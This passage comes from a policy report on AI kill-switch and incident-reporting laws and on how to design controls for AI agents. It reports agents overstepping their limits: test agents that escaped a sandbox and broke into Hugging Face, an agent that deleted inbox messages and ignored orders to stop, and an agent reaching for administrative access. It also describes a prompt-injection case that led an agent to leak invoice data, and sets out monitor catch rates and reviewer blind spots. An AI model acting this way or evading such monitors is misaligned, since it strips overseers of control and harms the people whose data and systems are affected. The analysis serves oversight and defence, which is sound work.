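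OpenAI has said it wants to formalize such practices. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on their most advanced models. It called its guidelines preliminary and said the company was still working on a framework to codify them.

### How state laws make frameworks binding

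GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws require developers to follow their own published policies and to make disclosures.

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Only those developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework. The law places no duties on a manufacturer that uses an invoice agent or on a small company that builds the agent on someone else's model.

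The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, chooses safeguards, protects its models from theft and responds to incidents. One item that directly concerns agents requires the developer to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. This requirement covers use inside laboratories more clearly than the EU AI Act does.

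But SB 53 does not specify what the developer's approach must be. One company could promise that an automated monitor will pause any internal agent that tries to leave its sandbox, while another could promise that staff will review a sample of logs every month. Both could satisfy the law, and each would then have to do what it had written. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. A company can materially change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

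This arrangement gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because vague promises are harder to break. Companies can also keep their most ambitious commitments out of the legally binding document. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU Code. The company said that its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

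The separation matters for a control such as Control Room, which OpenAI announced more than five months after publishing the governance framework. Unless the company writes the system into the document that California enforces, it could probably retire Control Room without breaking its framework. But OpenAI could not keep advertising the control after switching it off, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

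SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, to include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines by reference to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

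OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face break-in met none of these conditions, because it injured nobody and did limited damage. The state could answer that the agents had subverted the company's controls in a way the test was not meant to provoke, but the state would also have to show deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police is much further from meeting the definition.

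New York's law sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's. From 1 January 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified, and the reporting period had started when OpenAI connected its alert to the intrusion on 20 July, a report would have been due by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California.

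Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, addresses a weakness in the other two laws, under which the state depends largely on the company to reveal whether it has followed its framework. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) explains that SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review under its own policy, but that review covers procedure, not whether the company's safeguards work.

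Audits will be most useful where a company has made a precise promise. If OpenAI's legal framework included its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, an auditor could compare the times of the alerts and the pauses. An auditor would have far less to check at a company that had promised only to monitor its agents appropriately.

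## What would the proposed shutdown laws require?

SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois let each company choose its own controls. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to have a specific control in place before training, the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown." According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers would also have needed safety protocols, risk assessments and reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. Because these duties began before training, they would have covered even models that were never sold.

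Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting. He asked a group of experts for advice instead. Their 2025 report supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections but did not mention a kill switch, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. SB 53, which Newsom signed later that year, drew on the report and has no shutdown requirement. The idea of requiring a shutdown capability returned in the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in.

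### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' text, dated 13 July, sets size thresholds for both AI systems and companies. An AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it runs covered technology or a product that contains it, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

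California's SB 53 measures computing in arithmetic operations, while H.R. 9917 measures it in dollars. If cloud prices halved, a developer could use twice as much computing before reaching the federal bill's $100 million threshold, so falling prices would gradually remove models of a given size from its coverage. SB 53's revenue test includes all of a developer's revenue, but H.R. 9917's includes only revenue from the covered technology. A retailer with $100 billion in sales and a large model that earned $300 million would meet California's revenue test and fail the federal one.

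These figures might soon change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, would have to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would have to weigh national security, the cost to small businesses, what the systems can do and how developers release them.

| Company | Would the bill cover it? | Why? |
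|---|---|---|
| A developer that earns $10 billion from a model that cost $1 billion in computing | Yes | It meets every test |
| A software company that earns $40 million from invoice agents built on that model | No | It earns too little |
| A software company that earns $2 billion from agents built on that model | Probably | It sells a system that contains covered technology |
| The manufacturer that uses an invoice agent | No | It does not offer the agent to anyone else |
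| A developer that only publishes its model for download | Probably not | It does not offer the model as a service |
| A laboratory with no commercial product | No | It has no customers and no revenue |

The company with $2 billion in revenue could switch off its own agents but not the model they run on, which another company operates. The bill requires a company to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and it is unclear whether that includes a model the company rents.

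The bill places no duties on deployers, so the manufacturer would not need an approval step for large payments or a plan in case its agent's model stopped working. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes spreading cybersecurity duties more widely, with governments requiring developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control.

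Lieu said on CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers. He called this "a difficult problem" because developers cannot fix a model once other people have copies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He did not rule out including such models in an alert system later.

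The text may reach a little further than Lieu suggested. It doesn't require a covered company to have developed the model, so a cloud company that earned $500 million by hosting a large open-weight model could qualify. That company could cut off its own customers, but not someone running a copy at home. The Secretary could also change the definitions to include developers that publish their models, though no rule can enable a developer to shut down copies on other people's computers.

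### What companies would have to build

H.R. 9917 would not impose its main duties directly. It would give the Secretary 90 days to issue a rule that requires covered companies to maintain four technical capabilities:

- stopping inference, which is the process of running a model to produce output
- ending users' access
- suspending an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk
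- shutting the technology down.

If the provider of the model behind the invoice agent stopped inference, every agent that relied on the model would stall at its next query. Suspending only the manufacturer's account would stop its agent without affecting other customers. Suspending a use pattern could stop every agent doing a particular thing, such as sending money to newly added suppliers. That power could help with ordinary failures as well as disasters, because it covers violations of law or of the provider's terms of service.

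It is less clear what the power to shut a system down adds to the power to stop inference. Shutdown might also mean ending a model's training or taking it out of service permanently, but the bill defines neither term.

The bill also doesn't specify how quickly the controls must work. OpenAI says its Control Room can halt a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Unless the Secretary's rule set a time limit, a company that needed six hours could also say it maintained "a technical capability". The bill doesn't require agents to be left in a safe state either, so a shutdown could interrupt the manufacturer's agent halfway through a payment.

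The Secretary would have to consider a more gradual approach when there is evidence of a credible risk. Suppose a provider found that its model had begun to exceed spending limits in some customers' payment agents. It could slow the model down while staff investigated, then disable its use of payment tools but let it keep answering questions. If the problem continued, the provider could move customers to an earlier version and suspend the faulty one, with full shutdown as the last step.

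Moving customers to a backup or an earlier version would help businesses that depend on an agent the most. It also takes the most preparation, because the provider has to keep the older version ready and customers have to check that their agents still work with it. The Secretary would only have to consider whether to require any of this, and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

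The binding rule is due after 90 days, but the Secretary has 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system. Companies could therefore have to build the controls before seeing the government's advice on how to do it.

### What companies would have to report

Covered companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Such incidents include a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, or hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor. They also include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

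The broadest category is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to the system's own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The category has no minimum level of harm. If the manufacturer told its server agent to cut costs and the agent switched off its own activity log to save storage, the model's provider might have to report the incident.

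This is much wider than the definition in SB 53, which mostly requires deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk. Under a wide definition, officials could receive more minor reports than they can handle. But they would also get warnings before anyone was hurt, which were the warnings that mattered in OpenAI's case.

The public might learn little from the reports because the bill exempts the nonpublic information in them from federal and state freedom-of-information laws. As a result, another company could repeat a mistake that the government already knew about.

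### Emergency orders and penalties

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could determine that a covered incident had occurred and order the company to act. The response would have to be proportionate to the incident and could include any of the four required capabilities. The Secretary could not issue an order based only on an expected danger, but the definition of an incident is so broad that officials would rarely have to wait for serious harm.

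The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity data, warn affected users where it could, and confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify this, for example through an audit or inspection, and report to Congress.

Appeals would move quickly at first but would not pause the order. If the Secretary issued an order at noon on Monday 1 March 2027, the company could ask for reconsideration until noon on Wednesday. If it asked at the deadline, the Secretary would have until the following Monday, 8 March, to decide, and the request would count as refused if the Secretary did not respond. The company would also have until 30 April to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

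The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions under which the Secretary must lift it. A company that fixed the problem in a week would still need permission from the Secretary or the court to restart.

Companies could face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so the maximum fine for breaching an order would be nearly 15 times its daily AI revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual AI revenue, the same fine would be about 15% of daily AI revenue. The fine would therefore deter the largest companies least, though the government could also take them to court.

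One clause could weaken the main requirement. If a technical defect leads to a violation, the violation does not count as long as the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a faulty reporting form, but a company whose shutdown switch failed in an emergency could argue that this was also a technical defect and that it had 30 days to repair it. The bill does not require companies to test the switch regularly, so they might not discover that it doesn't work until an emergency.

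### Would the bill have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

Lieu presents the bill as an answer to incidents like this one. In August he argued for passing it by the end of the year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without authorisation. His office also reposted CNBC's account of similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta. All of these incidents happened during cybersecurity testing, which the bill largely exempts.

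A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as adversarial testing in a controlled environment that simulates real-world conditions. The government could argue that the environment stopped being controlled once OpenAI's agents reached the internet, and that nothing they did on Hugging Face's servers was part of the test.

OpenAI could rely on the words "other structured testing" to claim the exemption. The bill does not define that phrase and mentions a controlled environment only for red-teaming. OpenAI describes the events as part of "internal cybersecurity evaluations". The wording favours OpenAI, though exempting these events would be hard to reconcile with the sponsors' stated reasons for the bill. If the exemption applied, OpenAI would not have had to report the breach, and the Secretary could not have issued an emergency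 order.

The shutdown requirement may not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI sells AI services, but one of the models involved was a research model that it never meant to release. The bill's test for a covered company refers to technology that the company offers to others, which suggests that the duties apply only to that technology. But the required capabilities apply to "a covered technology" of the company, and a sufficiently expensive research model could fit that description. Congress could settle the question by adding "including technology used only internally".

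Even if the bill had covered the test, its shutdown requirement would have added little, because OpenAI could already stop the agents. OpenAI began halting the runs three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, so it would probably have finished before a Secretary could consult two other officials and draft an order.

The reporting duty could have mattered more, depending on when the 15 days began. If the period had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the break-in. If it had started when a team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, the government would have heard by mid-June. But the government would have had to recognise the danger in a report about agents reaching the internet, which OpenAI's staff had failed to do.

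The exemption would fit the facts better if Congress applied it to a test only while the system stayed inside the environment the tester had authorised. Companies could still provoke dangerous behaviour in a sandbox without reporting every result, but they would have to report an escape. Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* that the breach had exposed deep flaws in both AI regulation and laboratories' cybersecurity. The bill's current exemption would leave one of the regulatory flaws in place.

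### California's second attempt

Newsom returned to the kill switch in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The order places no duties on AI companies. It gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise whether several changes to the law would be feasible and effective. One was to require a kill switch for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation verifying "on an ongoing basis" that it worked. H.R. 9917 has no such requirement.

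The agency also had to consider placing verifiers inside large laboratories to check companies' safety frameworks. Another proposal would widen the list of incidents companies must report so that it includes the losses of control disclosed in 2026. OpenAI would then find it much harder to argue that SB 53 doesn't cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

California has a law for certifying such verifiers, SB 813, but none are certified yet. The order gives the agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants. If legislators passed a kill-switch law early that year, companies might have to wait for a qualified verifier to inspect their switches.

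The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations, released on 18 November, that would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

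A containment protocol could be more useful than a technical capability alone because it could specify which alerts require a shutdown, who decides and how quickly they must act. OpenAI lacked such rules in June. The recommendations also call for independent testing during training and development, so they would cover much more of a laboratory's internal work than H.R. 9917 clearly does.

None of this is law yet. Legislators would still have to define an emergency, set penalties and decide how a company could appeal. Newsom leaves office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on legislation after taking over.

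A California law would have effects far beyond the state. According to the State of California, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based in the state. If California ordered one of them to shut down a model, a manufacturer in Germany could lose the AI agent that handles its invoices.

### The other federal bills

Other members of Congress besides Lieu and Moran have proposed requiring kill switches. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) lists a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Representative Tom Kean among the recent proposals. According to the paper, some of the proposals would also let officials order the use of the switches.

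Feldgoise and colleagues explain that to stop an incident, an official must know where it comes from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. The person in control may not be the developer. H.R. 9917 handles this poorly because the Secretary could give orders only to covered companies. If an agent escaped and ran on rented servers, the Secretary could order its developer to act but could not use the bill to make a small hosting company disconnect the agent.

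The most important rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), takes a different approach. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four more sponsors, two from each party, and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees.

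The FRONTIER Act is closer to the state laws than to H.R. 9917. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether they were controlling catastrophic risks. The bill does not list a shutdown capability among the things a framework must contain.

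It does let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies prepare for a shutdown? | Yes, through four capabilities | Yes, through a containment protocol | No express duty |
| Would an outsider check the preparations? | Only after an order | Yes | The largest developers' verifiers might |
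| Who could order a stop? | Secretary of Homeland Security | The state | Secretary of Commerce |
| What would justify it? | An incident that has occurred | An emergency | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Could it reach internal use? | Unclear | Probably | Yes |
| When would an order end? | No set date | For legislators to decide | After 45 days if provisional, or 90 if final and not renewed |
| What would defying it cost? | Up to $20 million a day | For legislators to decide | Up to $10 million a day, with prison for wilful violations |

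The FRONTIER Act would give companies more protection against a mistaken order. The Secretary would normally have to give the company a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, and would have to prove at a hearing that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would need written findings, and each renewal would need new ones. But the company could not ask a court to suspend a provisional order unless it raised a constitutional claim, so it might have to wait weeks for a judge.

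Its orders would also be harder to evade. They would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped the developer continue the forbidden work. Unless an order said otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and new models trained substantially on the model's output.

The bill would cover an internal test like OpenAI's, but the Secretary would have to show a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face agents caused nothing close to that much harm. The Secretary could point to what such capable agents might have done next, but that would be hard to prove within days.

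The two House bills would also conflict with each other. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could authorise such an order only if it expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's procedure, and H.R. 9917 does not. If Congress passed both as written, the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably still act on lesser dangers but not on imminent catastrophic risks.

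Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### What would happen to state rules?

The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes another sponsor, Scott Peters, who prefers uniform standards to separate rules in fifty states. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states may exceed, according to Newsroom America.

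The word "new" could lead to disputes over which laws the bill covers. The bill bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it would displace laws already in force. California could argue that duties dating from January 2026 are not new. The sponsors' summary contradicts that argument, but a court would give more weight to the statute's text.

State shutdown rules are not on the list, so California could argue that it remained free to require a kill switch and to order a company to use it. The rule that makes the federal procedure exclusive applies only to federal officials, so it would not stop the state either. A developer could still claim that a state order conflicted with the federal scheme, for example if the Secretary of Commerce had examined the same model and decided to leave it running.

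California would find it much harder to check that the switch worked. Its plan relies on independent verification, one of the three areas the FRONTIER Act would close to states. The ban covers any assessment by "a person other than its developer", so the state could not easily get around it by sending its own inspectors. California would probably be able to require a switch but have to take the company's word that it worked, unless the federal verifier happened to test it.

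The FRONTIER Act leaves states more freedom to regulate companies that use agents, which they could still do through consumer protection, civil rights, contract, criminal or privacy law. For example, California could require a company to have a person approve an agent's decision to close a customer's account, as long as the rule placed no requirements on the model's developer.

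## What properties would a mandated control need?

A company could obey the AI Kill Switch Act and still have a shutdown switch that works too slowly or fails in an emergency. A mandate therefore has to name the control and describe what makes it work.

A good control operates outside the model, gives the agent as little access as possible and checks actions before they take effect. If the control breaks or someone stops the agent, the system should end up in a safe state. The control also needs records that nobody can alter unnoticed, a named person with authority to use it, and a test that an inspector can repeat.

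### Enforcement outside the model

A control that exists only as an instruction fails when the model misreads or ignores it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Both safeguards relied on the model to follow her instructions. If the email software had held every deletion until she confirmed it, that control would have worked even if the model misread or ignored her.

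*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends building shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's "reasoning loop". It warns that a sufficiently capable agent may resist attempts to shut it down.

The outside control can use AI. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a separate model checks the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this checker receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve an action.

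An outside control works only if every action the agent takes passes through it. Kaptein and colleagues consider this hardest to guarantee for agents that write and run their own code. For high-risk uses, they recommend limiting that ability or confining it to a sandbox.

### As little access as the task needs

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task requires. It would have prevented the Kiro outage, in which the agent had wider permissions than expected. It also needs no judgement while the agent runs, because an agent with no access to a live database cannot delete it, whatever commands the model generates.

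Permissions should also expire. The Singapore Consensus recommends time-limited credentials that the agent cannot pass on. Each morning, the invoice agent could receive permission to make payments and lose it when the day's batch ended, so an intruder who took over the agent at night could not send money.

Agents sometimes try to use more access than they need. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude needed to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control. An automated checker stopped it.

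Least privilege cannot prevent misuse of the permissions an agent needs. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners grant permissions, several participants described agents that stayed inside the workspace they were given but did more than they were asked. The invoice agent must be able to pay suppliers, so it could still pay the wrong one.

### A check before the action takes effect

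Checking beforehand matters most for actions that are impossible or impractical to undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, publishing a private message or sending money to a fraudster.

Whether an action is reversible depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Deleting a file does little harm if there is a backup, and a long-standing supplier will usually return a mistaken payment. A law that required approval whenever an agent used a listed tool would cover many harmless actions and miss some harmful ones.

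Anthropic sorts actions by their consequences. Claude can edit files inside the user's project without a check, because the user can review those changes in version control. Checks are focused on actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's environment.

However, software does not always recognise a tool's consequences. Yan had an AI model sort tools into categories, such as deleting, sending and spending, based on their names and descriptions, and then simulated rules that banned each category. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked, and they blocked 4% of those they should have allowed. For a small number of high-stakes tools, such as a connection to a bank, it would be safer for a person to assign the categories.

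Companies can also make some actions reversible. If the recruitment agent held each email for ten minutes before sending it, a recruiter could cancel mistaken rejections before any applicant saw them. The Singapore Consensus reports a related proposal from Google Cloud to group an agent's actions so that people can undo them together.

### Why checking single actions is not enough

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice agent may read confidential files to check contracts and may email outsiders to answer suppliers. The manufacturer does not want the agent to email an outsider after reading a confidential file, because the email could contain what the agent has just read. A gate that checked each action separately would allow both.

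Kaptein and colleagues therefore argue that rules should apply to an agent's path, the sequence of steps it has taken. Their policy function estimates the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its path, the proposed action and a shared record of other agents' actions. A simple rule for the manufacturer would return 0 for reading the file, 0 for emailing an outsider without having read it, and 1 for emailing an outsider after reading it.

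They also describe a graduated version, in which the company labels its data by sensitivity. When the agent proposes to send something outside the company, the function returns:

highest sensitivity level the agent has encountered ÷ top of the scale

On a ten-point scale, an email would score 0.1 if the agent had already read a price list at level 1, and 0.9 if it had read a payroll file at level 9. The score depends on what the agent has read, not on what the email says, so the rule could also hold up a harmless reply about delivery dates.

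*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a control of this kind. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the request looks fine because the tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable.

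One monitor tracked which files the agent had built from which data. It caught 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. Without its memory of those steps, it caught only 16.

Across 120 runs that contained an attack, letting the monitor block actions reduced the number of runs with unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120. These are good results, but the tests used two small models and scripted tasks, and assumed a complete record of what the agent had done. With an incomplete record, the monitor blocked so many uncertain cases that the agent finished only 77% of its legitimate tasks.

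Adding more rules can also block useful work. If twenty rules each assigned a harmless action a 5% chance of being a violation, Kaptein and colleagues' formula would give it a combined score of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 0.64. A gate that blocked anything above 0.5 would stop the action, even though its score under each rule was only 0.05.

The paper recommends first running new rules without enforcement to see what they would block. It also acknowledges that the scores from its own working system indicate only how serious a concern is, because nobody has yet checked them against real violation rates. A law that set a numerical cut-off for such scores would therefore be premature.

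### How false alarms affect approval

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day and one of those actions is harmful. A monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On an average day it would produce:

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false alarms.

That is about 100 false alarms for each true one. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmful actions are so rare that nearly all of its alarms are mistakes about harmless ones. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right in about 99% of cases, but would let through every harmful action the monitor had caught.

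Anthropic has published error rates for its two-stage checker, in which a fast filter flags suspicious actions and a slower check reviews them. The full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. The second figure is rough because the sample is small. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 actions.

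| Monitor | Share of harmful actions caught | False alarms a day | False alarms for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The illustrative monitor | 95% | 100 | About 105 |
| Anthropic's fast filter alone | 93% | 850 | About 910 |
| Anthropic's full checker | 83% | 40 | About 48 |

The slower check removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. A law that set only a minimum catch rate would favour the fast filter, even though no reviewer could properly investigate 850 alarms a day.

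Reducing the number of actions that need review would help more. If only 200 of the 10,000 actions were irreversible, and the harmful one was among them, the illustrative monitor would produce about two false alarms a day, few enough for a person to investigate carefully.

The gate can also block an action without asking anyone. When Anthropic's checker blocks an action, it sends the agent a reason, and the agent usually finds a safer way to continue. A person steps in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so most false alarms make the agent try again without taking any of the reviewer's time.

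### How well people oversee agents

Even when the number of alarms is manageable, reviewers miss problems because they tire of requests (approval fatigue) or trust the system too readily (automation bias).

In the largest recent study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

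Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since it was about to make the checker its default. The testers were also working in a practice environment, so they had less to lose than someone protecting their own files. But the gap is very large, and adding the human reviewers to the checker would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because they caught just six commands that it missed.

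Yan found that people did better in an easier setting. In the study, 113 American adults who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. The higher rate may reflect the short session, the plain descriptions and the large share of unwanted actions. In the same group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, so some approvals may have been deliberate.

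Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. When the agent then asked about an action beyond the task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Letting users set their own rules did not protect them better, mainly because they postponed most of the decisions until the agent asked.

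People reject more harmful requests when they have better information, but they still approve some. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. People who saw an ordinary approval prompt accepted 55.0% of the harmful requests. The rate was 32.5% with a full log of the agent's earlier steps, and 24.2% when the screen also explained the combined effect of those steps. The study was too small to show that adding the explanation was better than the log alone.

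The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the explanation. Even at 16 seconds each, approving all 10,000 actions in the earlier example would take about 45 hours of work every day.

People who face too many requests often turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had approved actions automatically. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewer fatigue and concludes that referring 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than referring five. This result supports the human studies but, because it comes from a model, adds no new evidence of how people behave.

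People who approve an agent's actions automatically may still be paying attention. The Singapore Consensus cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. People may also judge larger decisions better. Anthropic says users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. These rejections show that users don't approve everything, but the gap doesn't prove that they judge plans better, because most of the individual requests are probably harmless.

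A law that required only "human approval" would guarantee little. It would do more if it reserved approval for a few consequential actions and required each request to show what the action would do. The approval should also cover only the exact action shown. If a finance manager approved a €4,200 payment to a steel supplier and the agent then changed the bank account, the agent should need new approval.

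### A safe default when the control fails

An action gate is software and can crash. The company must then either stop its agents or let them continue without the gate. Kaptein and colleagues say that blocking is the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control. OpenAI also chose blocking for its Control Room system.

The same question arises when a gate lacks the information to decide. Hossain and colleagues' monitor classifies each action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In their tests the gate blocked unknown actions, but they suggest a company could send these to a person with an explanation of what is missing. That would be a good use of the reviewer's limited time.

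Blocking an action is a safe default for an agent that pays invoices, because the worst result is usually a late payment. It could be dangerous for an agent that controls a hospital's ventilation, because doing nothing may also cause harm. A law should therefore require companies to set a safe default for each use and justify it, rather than require every agent to stop.

### A safe state, and how much to shut down

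Article 14 of the EU AI Act refers to halting a system in a safe state, but someone has to define that state for each agent before it starts work. For the invoice agent, it could mean that no new payments leave the account, the agent loses its banking credentials, and staff receive a list of payments that the bank has sent but the ledger has not recorded. For the server agent, it could mean finishing or reversing an update already under way.

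The Singapore Consensus recommends that whoever controls an agent's environment be responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. It also suggests saving copies of the agent's memory. Without these copies, an agent that had stored a false supplier record could make the same mistake again after a company stopped and restarted it.

The right response also depends on how much needs to stop. Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explain that people can intervene at several levels, from the software that gives an agent access to its tools down to the hardware that runs the model. Each level allows narrow and broad interventions. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that offers several steps at the software level. The table combines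 these steps with CSET's examples.

| Level | Narrow intervention | Broad intervention | Who else could lose service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Stop one request, session or agent | Suspend a company's whole account | Everyone at that company who uses its agents |
| Network | Block one internet address | Disconnect many addresses | Unrelated services that use those addresses |
| Hardware | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect a whole data centre | Every customer whose work runs there |

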